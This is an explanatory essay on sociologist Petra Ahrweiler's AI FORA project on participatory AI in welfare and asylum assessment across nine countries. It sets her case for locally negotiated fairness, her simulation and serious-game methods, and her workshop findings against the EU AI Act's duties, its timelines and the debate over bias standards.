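# Petra Ahrweiler on participatory, value-sensitive AI governance

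## Who Petra Ahrweiler is and what her project studied

Petra Ahrweiler is a sociologist who studies how societies produce new technology and how governments steer it. She has held a chair in the sociology of technology and innovation at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, in Germany, since 2013, and has directed the university's TISSS Lab (technology and innovation sociology, social simulation) since 2017. Her doctoral thesis, published as a book in 1995, dealt with how artificial intelligence (AI) research became established as a field in Germany, according to her curriculum vitae on the university's website. Most of her later work concerned innovation policy. With Nigel Gilbert and Andreas Pyka she developed SKIN, a computer simulation of the networks in which organisations create and exchange knowledge, and she used simulation to evaluate research policies before they took effect. She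 was a professor in Dublin from 2007 to 2015, was a guest professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for part of that time, and presided over the European Social Simulation Association from 2020 to 2022.

From 2021 to 2024, Ahrweiler led AI FORA ("Artificial Intelligence for Assessment"), an international study of how public administrations use AI to decide who receives public social services. The results appear in two open-access books. Ahrweiler's *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025) covers the fieldwork from nine countries, and Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (2026) covers the computer models that followed from it. The books have many contributors, who do not all make the same claims as Ahrweiler.

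### Social assessment

Social assessment means judging applicants against criteria to decide who is eligible for a public service, and for how much of it. Pensions, unemployment benefits, kindergarten places and asylum all involve it. In Catalonia, Spain, for example, municipal social workers have to share limited resources among people with several serious needs at once. In some municipalities, they use a digital form, the Self-Sufficiency Matrix (SSM-Cat), to rate how well an applicant can manage daily life without help across 13 dimensions. The ratings help them recognise complex cases and choose and follow up the support. Albert Sabater and his co-authors, who studied the matrix for Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, explain that the authorities wanted to reduce the discretion of individual social workers and make allocation comparable between towns.

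If a town can pay for ten places in a programme and twenty people need one, ten people go without, however good the form is, and the criteria determine which ten. Ahrweiler and her co-authors Jennifer Abe and Martin Neumann conclude that social assessment has to discriminate in order to help. Welfare states offer services to even out unequal life chances, so the purpose is anti-discriminatory. But because the services are scarce, giving them to applicants with certain attributes means withholding them from others. A society can shift the balance between helping and discriminating, but it cannot separate them.

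"Discriminate" here means making any distinction between people who receive a service and people who do not, including distinctions almost everyone would defend, such as the one between a destitute applicant and a wealthy one. In that sense the argument is hard to dispute, but it does not establish which distinctions are unjust. It does mean that governments cannot avoid the choice by using a sufficiently objective software system, as they hope to. Somebody still has to decide whose need counts for more, and Ahrweiler and her co-authors hold that the answer differs between societies and keeps changing within them.

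### What changes when AI does the assessing

Administrations mostly turn to AI for efficiency and objectivity. The software may check whether a person qualifies for a benefit now, or estimate the risk that someone will later need a service or commit fraud. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann are more doubtful about the forecasts than about the eligibility checks. A statistical pattern can hold for a group and still be wrong about an individual, so acting on a forecast before anything has happened is difficult to justify to that person.

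The more familiar worry is about data. A machine-learning system is trained on records of past applicants and officials' decisions about them. Training adjusts the system until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible, and the agency then uses it on new applicants. If officials turned down one ethnic group more often than others with the same needs, the system can reproduce that pattern even though nobody wrote it down as a rule. Removing ethnicity from the records may not fix the problem, because an address or a school can carry much of the same information.

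Bias can also enter at other points. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann go through the stages at which it does so, drawing on earlier work by David Danks and Alex London:

- The data may leave out relevant facts about applicants or include facts that should not count.
- The algorithm may give some variables too much weight.
- Staff may turn a probability into a flat yes or no, or take the output as objectively true.
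- The use of the system produces new data, which can feed the same errors back into it.

Officials and courts reinterpret welfare rules as social values change, but a trained model keeps applying the standards of the period its data came from until someone retrains it.

Some evidence that this matters in practice comes from a study the three authors cite, in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined software that American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Volunteers with no experience of criminal justice predicted about as accurately from seven features of each person as the software did from 137. That result weakens the claim that machines judge better than people, but it comes from criminal justice and concerns accuracy, and a perfectly accurate system could still be unfair. In a case closer to the subject, a Dutch court stopped the use of a system for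 detecting welfare fraud because its handling of personal data violated the right to privacy.

Human officials are not necessarily safer than algorithms. Elina Treyger and colleagues, who surveyed Americans about algorithmic decisions in a sub-study of AI FORA, point out that human decision-makers have long disadvantaged the same groups that algorithms now put at risk. They consider it an open question whether algorithms make things better or worse for those groups, and expect the answer to vary by type of decision. In most agencies, a person still makes the final decision, and outsiders often cannot tell how much the software contributed. AI raises the stakes mainly because a flawed model affects every applicant the agency assesses with it, not just the cases that one prejudiced official handles.

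### The design of AI FORA

Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann place the project in a line of earlier proposals. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan had argued that the public has to agree on the trade-offs an AI system makes between values, so one human supervisor is not enough. He called this "society in the loop". Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz had suggested testing AI systems in a simulated environment before anyone relies on them. AI FORA set out to apply both ideas to social assessment by finding out how existing systems work, asking the people concerned what they would prefer, and trying out the alternatives in simulation.

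The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, funded the project for three and a half years with about €1.5 million, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness* (2025). The university coordinated the project with partners including the University of Surrey, the University of Augsburg and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The original plan, still shown on the University of Augsburg's *AI FORA* page, was to study six countries: Germany, Estonia, Spain, India, China and the USA. Researchers in Iran, Nigeria and Ukraine joined later and financed their own work.

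To find contrasting countries, the team started from a well-known map by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which uses survey answers to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The team looked for at least one country in each cluster on the map, and also considered level of digitisation, form of government and size. Mexico was on the list but dropped out. Because the team picked these nine countries for their differences, the selection is well suited to discovering whether ideas of fair allocation vary at all, but less suited to measuring how much they vary between countries in general.

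The table lists the service each team studied, the tool involved, and Ahrweiler's classification of AI use from the closing chapter of the 2025 volume.

| Country | Service studied | Tool | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Catalonia) | Municipal social services | Self-Sufficiency Matrix | In use |
| Estonia | Advice for unemployed people | Estimate of when a client is likely to find work | In use |
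| Germany | Asylum procedure | Speech software that suggests an applicant's region of origin | Partial |
| Iran | Targeted cash subsidies | Algorithms that assess household eligibility | In use |
| India (Tamil Nadu) | Subsidised food rations | Biometric databases and distribution algorithms | Partial |
| Nigeria | National cash transfers | Detailed poverty maps for finding recipients | Partial |
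| Ukraine | Support for war veterans | Diia, a government services app | In use |
| China (Shanghai) | Community care for elderly people | Care and health-monitoring system | In use |
| USA (Peoria, Illinois) | Mental health services | AI for diagnosis and needs assessment, reviewed nationally | In use |

The last column needs some care because Ahrweiler counts as AI both machine learning and any software that recognises patterns in large databases. She adds that it is unclear whether India's ration system uses machine learning at all. For Spain, she writes of "any AI system that would be based on" the matrix, which suggests that the matrix itself is an ordinary scoring form. The table is therefore good evidence that digital systems for sorting applicants have spread widely, but much weaker evidence about machine learning in welfare offices.

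The cases also differ in scale and depth. The Iranian team examined a national subsidy scheme, while the Chinese team examined one virtual nursing home in a district of Shanghai. Staff turnover in the USA ended the research in Peoria before its participatory phase. Iran and Nigeria had no money for Safe Spaces, the project's workshops with vulnerable groups at Benedictine monasteries. Ahrweiler acknowledges that unequal funding and access to the people concerned limit comparisons between the countries.

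### From fieldwork to models

Social scientists led the work for the 2025 volume. They used interviews, document analysis, surveys and workshops to find out how each service selects its recipients and what people think of the result. Computer scientists led the 2026 volume, which turns some of those findings into models and reports on discussions of the results with policymakers. It covers only Spain, Germany, Estonia, Iran and India because, Ahrweiler notes, a lack of resources prevented the planned modelling for Ukraine, China, the USA and Nigeria.

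This second stage combined rulesets, agent-based models and serious games.

A *ruleset* is the explicit list of weighted criteria used to assess applicants in a model or a game. Ahrweiler and Gilbert use "Ruleset 1" for the rules an agency follows today and "Ruleset 2" for the replacement that participants propose. Writing down Ruleset 1 requires research, because much of what officials do is based on habit and doesn't appear in any regulation.

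An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which individual actors, such as applicants and social workers, follow programmed rules at each step and produce system-wide results by interacting. For instance, a backlog forms without being programmed when simulated applicants arrive faster than simulated social workers can deal with them, and it may affect some kinds of applicant more than others.

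A *serious game* is a game people play to study or improve a real decision process, in this case the allocation of services. Players might act as social workers with a fixed budget and a set of fictional applicants, decide whom to help, and then discuss and vote on changes to the rules.

The project planned to move from the model of current practice to the game, and then to a prototype AI system that applies the rules the players agreed on. Martha Bicket, who worked on the Spanish, Estonian and German models, reports that only the Spanish study went through the whole sequence. Ahrweiler has since extended the approach beyond welfare to AI in disaster management, as one of the coordinators of FORTHEM's *Participatory AI for Climate*.

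### Her three claims about governance

Ahrweiler's position on how governments should handle AI in social services comes down to three claims.

Ahrweiler argues that the people concerned should negotiate the values in the system. When the 2025 volume appeared, she told Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz that the development of such systems "requires the participation of all social stakeholders, including vulnerable groups". By stakeholders she means officials, policymakers, developers and civil society organisations as well as the people who apply for help. In her single-authored closing chapter of Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, she warns against "participation washing", or consulting people in a way that has no effect on the decision. She writes that participatory methods create legitimacy only when they demonstrably shape outcomes.

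In the same statement to the university, Ahrweiler said that it is "not sufficient to develop a single, standardized AI system" for social assessment and deploy it worldwide. She wants flexible systems that take account of local context and can adapt as a society reconsiders its criteria. The project calls this value-sensitive AI. In her chapter with Abe and Neumann, she makes the stronger claim that no approach to social assessment would be perceived as fair everywhere.

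Ahrweiler argues that governments should test rules in simulation before they apply them to anyone. She describes policy modelling as a form of "ex ante evaluation", or evaluation in advance. An administration would build a model of its service, run the existing and proposed rules on a simulated population, and compare who receives help under each. In her view, this would let the administration discover unintended consequences early and avoid the cost of developing a system that does not work.

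## Why Ahrweiler wants fairness negotiated locally

An official who assesses a welfare application has to decide whether the applicant is needy, deserves help and is telling the truth. Ahrweiler regards these decisions as value judgements about who should get what from the state, and the rest of her argument depends on this. Better data doesn't remove the need for judgement. Even if an agency knows exactly how long someone has been out of work, it still has to decide whether a person who resigned should get as much help as one whose factory closed.

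Such judgements differ between societies. In a chapter, Ahrweiler and four co-authors report that most welfare systems assess an applicant's circumstances at the time of the application, such as age, employment and household, while in Spain fairness means considering the applicant's whole biography. India uses "positive discrimination" to compensate people for disadvantages of caste. They also write that China's social credit system rewards desirable behaviour with access to public goods, but the project's own fieldwork gives that example little support. The Chinese team studied care for elderly people in Shanghai and found that they received more care if they asked for it, had relatives in the community or knew the staff.

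People within one society also disagree, and their views change. European governments, for instance, keep revising what refugees can claim. The co-authors remark that nobody would allocate benefits today using training data from the French Revolution, and they see no reason to think that using less outdated data is harmless.

Ahrweiler concludes that one standardised system cannot be fair everywhere. Here, as in her statement to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, she objects to a single system deployed worldwide, which does not rule out AI in welfare offices or uniform rules within a country. She and her co-authors worry about the export of such systems. A few companies, mostly American, build the software with data from their own countries, and a government that buys it also adopts a foreign idea of fairness. Ahrweiler and her co-authors call this "colonial AI". However, her summary of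 the nine country studies does not describe an agency that imported a system and applied its criteria unchanged, so for now this is a warning about what could happen.

The co-authors argue that a government would not avoid the problem by training the software on its own records, because local records still contain past values and discrimination. They think it is technically possible, in principle, to build a system that follows an applicant's life course or adapts to reforms, but developers would need to know what people now consider fair. Ahrweiler therefore wants the people concerned to help set the criteria. She puts particular weight on applicants whom the existing system has failed, because they know its flaws from experience.

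The weakest step in the argument is from disagreement to unfairness. Even if no approach would be *perceived* as fair everywhere, people can be wrong about fairness, so disagreement alone does not prove that every common standard would be unfair. The conclusion follows only if a fair rule needs the agreement of the people who live under it.

### Whether she rejects shared principles

Ahrweiler wants fairness negotiated locally but does not reject shared principles. With Abe and Neumann, she writes that people everywhere regard fairness as worth achieving, although they interpret it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence for Assessment* (2022), a talk about the project, she combined the slogan "no one-fits-all approach" with the hope of a "cohesive model of global justice" that would integrate national values.

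In Ahrweiler's 2025 volume, Gerhard Kruip, Elisabeth Späth and Albert Sabater give the most explicit defence of universal standards. They reject moral relativism, the view that no norm holds for everyone. They point out that respect for other cultures is itself a general norm, so anyone who defends diversity on that ground already accepts one universal principle. They also distinguish a norm's origin from its validity, so a norm that comes from one culture can still bind others if there are good reasons for it.

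To test norms, they turn to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that excludes and coerces nobody. Real discussions fall short of this, so their results stay open to correction. Ahrweiler's argument needs the premise that a rule is justified partly by the agreement of the people it affects, and Habermas's account provides it. His account also implies that a local agreement doesn't count if it leaves out some of those people.

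Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann are more tentative and say only that universal principles may lie behind the local interpretations. They cite a survey by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues about predictions in criminal justice. People with different backgrounds and values largely agreed on what makes it unfair to use a fact about someone, such as that it is private, irrelevant or outside the person's control. One survey about criminal justice cannot establish what people in nine countries think about welfare, but it does show that people can agree on reasons even when they disagree about outcomes.

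### The games and the national scores

To see whether national culture shapes such decisions, the AI FORA project used the best-known attempt to measure it, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. He surveyed more than 116,000 IBM employees between 1967 and 1973 and scored each country on several dimensions. These include power distance, which is how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal, and individualism, as opposed to loyalty to a group. The team built serious games in which each choice stood for a position on one of these dimensions, and compared the players' behaviour with their country's scores.

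The first was the "Corona Game", set in the pandemic. Players needed money and happiness to survive but risked infection in public places. At the bank they could buy shares, pay for their own protection, fund vaccine research or donate to infected people, so their choices distinguished individual from collective priorities. At the town hall they could vote to change the rules, for example by introducing an income tax and health care. Groups in Spain and Germany played the game. The Spanish players concentrated on inclusion and communication, and the German players on efficiency, discipline and coordination. Ahrweiler reports that this difference confirmed the pattern in Hofstede's scores.

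Ahrweiler doesn't say how many people played in these sessions and reports no statistical test. Members of the research team recorded and interpreted the conversations, so they could have found what they expected to find. She thinks this kind of interpretive research doesn't need a representative sample, because every member of a society carries that society's "footprint".

If so, the Chinese players should have had it too. Twelve students who had grown up in China and were studying in Ireland played the "Unemployment Game", which simulates a job market. Each received an invented identity with an age, gender, education and place of residence. A job agency then assessed them using an algorithm they did not know at first. They could pay 50 credits to change it for one round or 100 to change it permanently, provided a majority agreed in a secret vote.

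China scores high on power distance, so the team expected the students to tolerate inequality and leave the algorithm alone. Instead, the students quickly noticed bias by gender, ethnicity and place of residence, and worked together to remove it. China scores low on individualism, so the team also expected players to reject selfish strategies and put the system first, but the results did not support this either. The students accepted distinctions by education most easily. Ahrweiler suggests this may be because they had invested heavily in their own education.

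A dozen students at foreign universities tell us little about China. The German and Spanish groups were not national samples either, so it would be inconsistent to count their results as confirmation while discounting the Chinese ones. Ahrweiler herself concludes that "not much more than well-known country stereotypes were roughly confirmed". This result weakens any argument that relies on whole nations having distinct ideas of fairness, but it is less of a problem for her claim that people within a country disagree.

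### From countries to local cases

National scores also have a problem that Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann call the ecological fallacy. A country's score is an average, so it does not show what any particular person or community values. A welfare office that set its criteria by the national score could therefore misjudge most of its applicants. For that reason, and because unequal resources already limited comparisons between the countries, the project relied on studies of particular services in particular places.

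The framework for these studies is the "culture cube", which Abe and colleagues originally developed for a programme to reduce inequalities in mental health in California. Three of its elements are things an observer can see:

- the programme, including the AI system in use;
- the place, both geographical and organisational;
- the persons, meaning applicants, staff and anyone else with a part in the service.

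Researchers usually learn about the other three only by asking. "Culture" covers assumptions about fairness, such as whether people trust a machine or an official more and which of them should have the final say. "Challenges" are obstacles to a fair system, such as corruption or officials who ignore applicants. "Changes" are improvements each group wants. In the German study, the programme is the asylum procedure with its speech software, and the persons include refugees, officials and volunteers who help with applications. These groups might well disagree about what a fair procedure would look like.

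The cube is a list of questions, with no formula for combining the answers. A developer can use it to find where a community disagrees, but someone still has to decide how the software should handle the disagreement.

### What refugees in Germany reported

The German study shows what this local approach can find. More than half of the people who apply for asylum in Germany have no passport or similar document, so the authorities use the speech software. Späth, who led the research, interviewed people who support refugees and held group sessions with refugees, including a "world café", where participants discuss a different question at each table. She wanted to know what criteria the refugees felt officials had judged them by.

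They named far more criteria than the official guidelines contain, including religion, the size of the family back home and personal charisma. Their supporters confirmed most of these impressions. The study also found that decisions on protection differed between Germany's federal states, and that staff interpreted and weighted the same criteria differently. Ahrweiler takes this as evidence against a view she often hears from administrators, that the law covers everything and the decision is therefore clear.

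The team did not check the refugees' list with the decision-makers, whose norms it studied only through documents. An applicant may believe that charisma decided the case when the official was following a country report. The interviews show what refugees experienced and give investigators good leads, but they do not prove that officials applied hidden criteria. To test that, researchers would need to question officials or compare the files of similar applicants.

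The finding is still useful for designing AI. If officials in different states weight the same facts differently, a system trained on their decisions would learn a mixture of weightings that no legislature chose.

### Workshops in monasteries

Refugees and other vulnerable people may not speak openly in front of officials and experts. Ahrweiler and her co-authors argue that the venue matters because a university can intimidate people with little education and a company can put off people with little money. They think a public agency would be the worst choice, because that is where these people failed to get the help they needed. The project therefore held its nine Safe Spaces workshops at four Benedictine monasteries, which are remote, often known locally for helping the poor, and able to accommodate groups.

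| Case study | Monastery | Workshops | Participants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Nütschau | 3 | Refugees, some without a secure status, and other migrants |
| Spain | Montserrat | 2 | Migrant workers |
| India | Shantivanam | 2 | Women of low caste or no caste, people from very poor villages |
| Ukraine | Kylemore, Ireland | 1 | Refugees from the war |
| China | Kylemore, Ireland | 1 | The twelve students |

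The monasteries provided rooms and found participants through their own networks. Nütschau could bring in refugees to whom it had given church asylum. At Kylemore, Ukrainian refugees explained how they used the Diia app and suggested improvements to policymakers and developers who joined online. In the last row of the table, Ahrweiler applies the label "vulnerable" to young people studying abroad, which stretches the term rather far.

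The organisers had worried that a monastery would seem too religious, but none of the respondents to their feedback survey thought so, and nearly all considered the venue a Safe Space. Ahrweiler acknowledges that language problems kept the team from using the questionnaire at every workshop and that the results are not representative. She reports only what most respondents answered. The results are also limited because the hosts recruited many of the guests, so people who dislike monasteries may never have come, and because no group met elsewhere for comparison. Most importantly, the survey covered whether people felt comfortable and free to speak, but not whether anyone acted on what they said.

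Participants in the Indian workshops told the team that their food rations lasted about 20 days a month, and that issuing ration cards per household put single mothers at a disadvantage. They wanted a card for each kitchen instead. In her talk, Ahrweiler also listed "one nation, one ration" among their wishes. A uniform national entitlement makes sense for migrant workers, who have little use for rations tied to a local shop. Local negotiation can thus lead to a demand for more standardisation, which is compatible with Ahrweiler's objection to a worldwide system but not with a general preference for local rules.

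### When local values are unjust

India is also the hardest case for her position. The state distributes subsidised food rations through "Fair Price Shops". Ahrweiler reports that caste and other traditional hierarchies affect who gets access and how staff treat people. The Indian team uses the term "cultural resistance" to mean that traditional values partly defeat the state's rules. If AI should reflect the values of the society that uses it, it is unclear why it should exclude these.

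Ahrweiler describes a struggle in India between constitutional and traditional values, and warns that AI will influence the outcome. She wants a system that can correct inequalities rooted in cultural norms, and workshops that include the people who suffer from them, so she is not defending the hierarchy. Her answer is reasonable, though incomplete, because a society rarely has one set of values, and the women at Shantivanam belong to Indian culture as much as the shopkeepers do.

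But it leaves open what should happen if everyone takes part and the majority still prefers the hierarchy. Ahrweiler needs the limit that Kruip, Späth and Sabater provide. A rule that ranks people by birth fails their test, whatever a particular community decides, because the people at the bottom could not freely agree to it. Her view is therefore defensible if some principles, such as non-discrimination, bind every system, while communities negotiate how to apply them. Ahrweiler seems to accept this, but her chapters in the 2025 volume do not list the rights that no local agreement may override.

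### When participation changes nothing

The other serious objection is that participation may be empty. Abeba Birhane and co-authors warned in 2022 that colonial projects had often cited participation to claim legitimacy, and that companies might now consult the public mainly to refine their own products. They asked for participation that gives people real influence. Ahrweiler replies that AI FORA included public authorities and software developers, so that the people who could change a system would hear what was wrong with it. The project also presented its results at policy workshops.

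Cooperation with public authorities went smoothly mainly in Spain and Estonia, where researchers and officials already knew each other. Elsewhere, policymakers had little time and wanted quick results. The Estonian team shared its findings with the national unemployment fund, which could use them to improve how it introduces its software, but that study relied on interviews with the fund's staff and had no Safe Space. Germany and India held most of the workshops with vulnerable people but had weaker links to government. Only Spain had both workshops with vulnerable people and strong links to government. In her closing assessment, Ahrweiler does not name a welfare rule that an agency changed because participants asked for it. She says that the project's effects may take time to appear and that her assessment is the subjective view of the project's coordinator.

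Because values keep changing, the results of a single consultation would go out of date even if an agency followed them. Ahrweiler therefore proposes permanent forms of participation: citizen panels, co-design workshops, and community scorecards, where users rate a service and discuss the ratings with the people who run it.

Independent researchers share the aim but are less sure of the results. In a proposal for a conference workshop, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) see only "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They warn of "pseudo-participation" and note that practitioners vary widely in their methods and in how much influence they give the public. They want to evaluate methods including citizen panels and co-design workshops, which often lack follow-up and involve too narrow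 a range of participants. Even Barcelona's Decidim, an online platform through which residents influence city planning, has trouble keeping people engaged and dealing with conflicting interests.

Two of their suggestions would strengthen Ahrweiler's proposals. The first is to record what participation changes. Boston has documented which changes to its plans came from public comments, and a similar record for a welfare system would be better evidence against participation washing than a survey showing that participants were satisfied. The second is to require participation through procurement, because most agencies buy their AI from private companies and a panel that first meets after the purchase may have little left to decide. Saxena and colleagues discuss contracts that require the seller to hold public workshops during design and testing, and Amsterdam is trying out rules that require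 companies to show how they will involve citizens.

By 2021, at least 20 American cities and counties had gone further and passed laws that put police purchases of surveillance technology under public oversight. Saxena and colleagues report that these laws have slowed the police in acquiring it. Citizen panels, co-design workshops and scorecards give participants no comparable power unless the agency commits beforehand to act on what participants decide.

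## How her position compares with the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets common rules for AI in all member states, including three of the countries AI FORA studied (Germany, Estonia and Spain). These common rules differ from the standardisation Ahrweiler objects to, which is deploying a single system everywhere. The Act regulates how organisations build, check and use many different systems, and does not specify who should receive a benefit.

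### What the Act requires of welfare and asylum systems

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. Two entries on that list concern social assessment:

- systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them;
- systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including the reliability of the evidence.

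The speech software in German asylum procedures appears to fall under the second entry. The Estonian estimate of when a client will find work is a less clear case, because it guides advice and does not decide eligibility. The Catalan matrix is probably not covered, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

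Oddly, this means if participants use Ahrweiler's method to agree on weighted criteria and an agency programs them as ordinary software, the agency would probably owe none of the high-risk duties. The duties would apply if it instead trained a machine-learning model to imitate the same criteria, as AI FORA planned to do.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. An agency may still assess income and health to decide on a disability benefit, but cutting someone's housing support because of a low score for their online behaviour could fall under the ban.

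For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the system or has it developed, and the "deployer", which uses it. An agency that builds its own software is both.

Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This addresses part of Ahrweiler's worry about imported systems, because a company could not simply train a model on American welfare records and sell it to a Spanish town.

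Checking whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally prevents organisations from processing. Providers of high-risk systems already had a limited exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to deployers. Deployers may use such data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The amendment permits them to make these checks but doesn't require them to.

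For human oversight, the Act requires providers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

Before a public body first uses a high-risk welfare or asylum system, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The body then sends the results to the national supervisory authority. For welfare systems, a summary also goes into a public EU database, but entries on asylum systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

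### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have access to a working regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial for new AI systems |
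| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk welfare and asylum systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for systems that public authorities were already using, unless a significant design change brings them in earlier |

An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. Data protection law and discrimination law still protect people who apply for benefits during that time.

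### How standards fill in the details

The Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify which test to run or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply these details. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

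Following a standard is voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, explain that companies rarely choose another route because proving compliance by other means costs more and takes longer. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Providers of welfare and asylum systems check their own compliance and then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

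The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025), they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The bias standard is therefore unfinished. Two related documents on data quality and unwanted bias appeared in 2024, but Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that neither is a harmonised standard or addresses the hard question of what counts as bias.

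### The case for common rules

The German asylum study provides one of the best arguments for common rules, although that was not its purpose. It found that officials in different federal states weighted the same criteria differently. Refugees usually can't choose which office decides their case, so it is hard to defend such differences as respect for local values. Common rules would at least require every office that uses AI to examine the same kinds of risk.

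They also make the law more predictable. Companies know what they must do before they sell a system in several countries, and applicants have the same basic protections wherever they live. Davis and Schmidt count legal certainty among the main benefits of standards. The 2026 amendments cite the danger that countries will interpret and apply the Act differently if standards and guidance arrive late.

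The Act is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company documented its data and whether an official had the power to overrule the system. It would be much harder to check whether software reflects "the values of the community". The Act's enforcement still has gaps, because providers of welfare systems assess themselves and each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

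Finally, common rules can protect minorities from local majorities. If a majority wanted welfare software to rank applicants by ethnicity or religion, EU law would forbid it no matter how many people had taken part in the decision. Ahrweiler's account of caste in India shows why any system of local negotiation needs such a limit.

### Why critics doubt that standards can settle fairness

A system can treat groups equally in one sense only by treating them unequally in another. Suppose an agency has 60 places in a programme and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B are in serious need. The agency gives every place to someone in serious need.

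| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Needy applicants helped in A | Needy applicants helped in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal success rate for all applicants | 30 | 30 | 50% | 100% |
| Equal chance for applicants in serious need | 40 | 20 | 67% | 67% |

Under the first rule, both groups have the same success rate, but needy people in group A are half as likely to get help as those in group B. The second rule removes that difference, but twice as many applicants then succeed in group A as in group B. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and better data would not help, because the agency in this example already knows exactly who is in need.

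Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act has handed this sort of decision to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. The standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to make the choice themselves, and they may never finish if they wait for everyone with an interest to agree. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the many settings in which people use AI. In a January 2025 draft, the Commission told the standards bodies to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights, but experts, too, disagree about fairness.

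Gornet and Maxwell go further and conclude that technical standards cannot certify that a system respects fundamental rights. In their view, a court has to decide whether a difference in treatment violates someone's rights, because the answer depends on the circumstances. They also doubt that the drafting process represents the public. Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, but members pay fees, and industry is the largest group in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards often become European standards, so someone like a single mother on benefits is unlikely to take part in the drafting.

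These objections are stronger against a standard that sets one numerical threshold for fairness than against one that regulates procedure, for example by requiring providers to report results for each group and explain which measure of fairness they chose and why. Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can encourage such practices. A system that meets a harmonised standard must still comply with discrimination law, so a court could rule against it even if it has a CE mark. If the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications.

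### Where Ahrweiler stands

Ahrweiler offers her method as a way to carry out the Act. In her closing chapter of Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, she describes participatory modelling as "a practical methodology" for the Act's provisions on stakeholder involvement, bias detection and continuous monitoring. She also supports some standardisation, calling for "robust standards" for the quality and comparability of data and warning that legal safeguards may fail without them.

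Ahrweiler worries about compliance that exists only on paper. Drawing on the Spanish study, she writes that the Act's duties "cannot remain box-ticking exercises" and need continuous community involvement, auditing and adaptation to local conditions. The 2026 amendments give some support to her concern. They require the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, to produce a questionnaire template that simplifies the impact assessment, and they let agencies reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. This will save small municipalities work, but an agency could fill in the questionnaire without speaking to any applicants.

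Two of the three kinds of provision she names are binding. Providers must look for bias and monitor their systems after release. She gives the Act more credit for stakeholder involvement than its text supports.

| Where participation appears | What the text provides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, in the preamble | Agencies "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society | No |
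| Codes of conduct | Organisations may commit to stakeholder participation in design | No |
| Drafting of harmonised standards | Participants must enhance balanced representation and effective participation | Yes, but only for standard-setting |

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to what she wants. An organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or their representatives, "where appropriate". That leaves agencies considerable room to decide that consultation isn't appropriate. Neither law gives applicants a general right to help choose the criteria by which a welfare system assesses them, so Ahrweiler is asking for more than the Act requires.

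### Who should decide what fairness means?

The critics of standardisation would leave contested cases to judges, while Ahrweiler wants the people concerned to negotiate the criteria. The two approaches are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Legislators and courts can rule out discrimination, and local participants can choose among the remaining lawful options, such as whether to prioritise the most severe cases or the people who have waited longest. Standards bodies would then specify how to measure and report the effects of that choice.

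Whether this division works depends partly on the unfinished bias standard. If the standard prescribes one measure of fairness for all welfare systems, local participants will have little left to decide. If it instead requires providers to justify their choice of measure, a participatory process could supply the justification.

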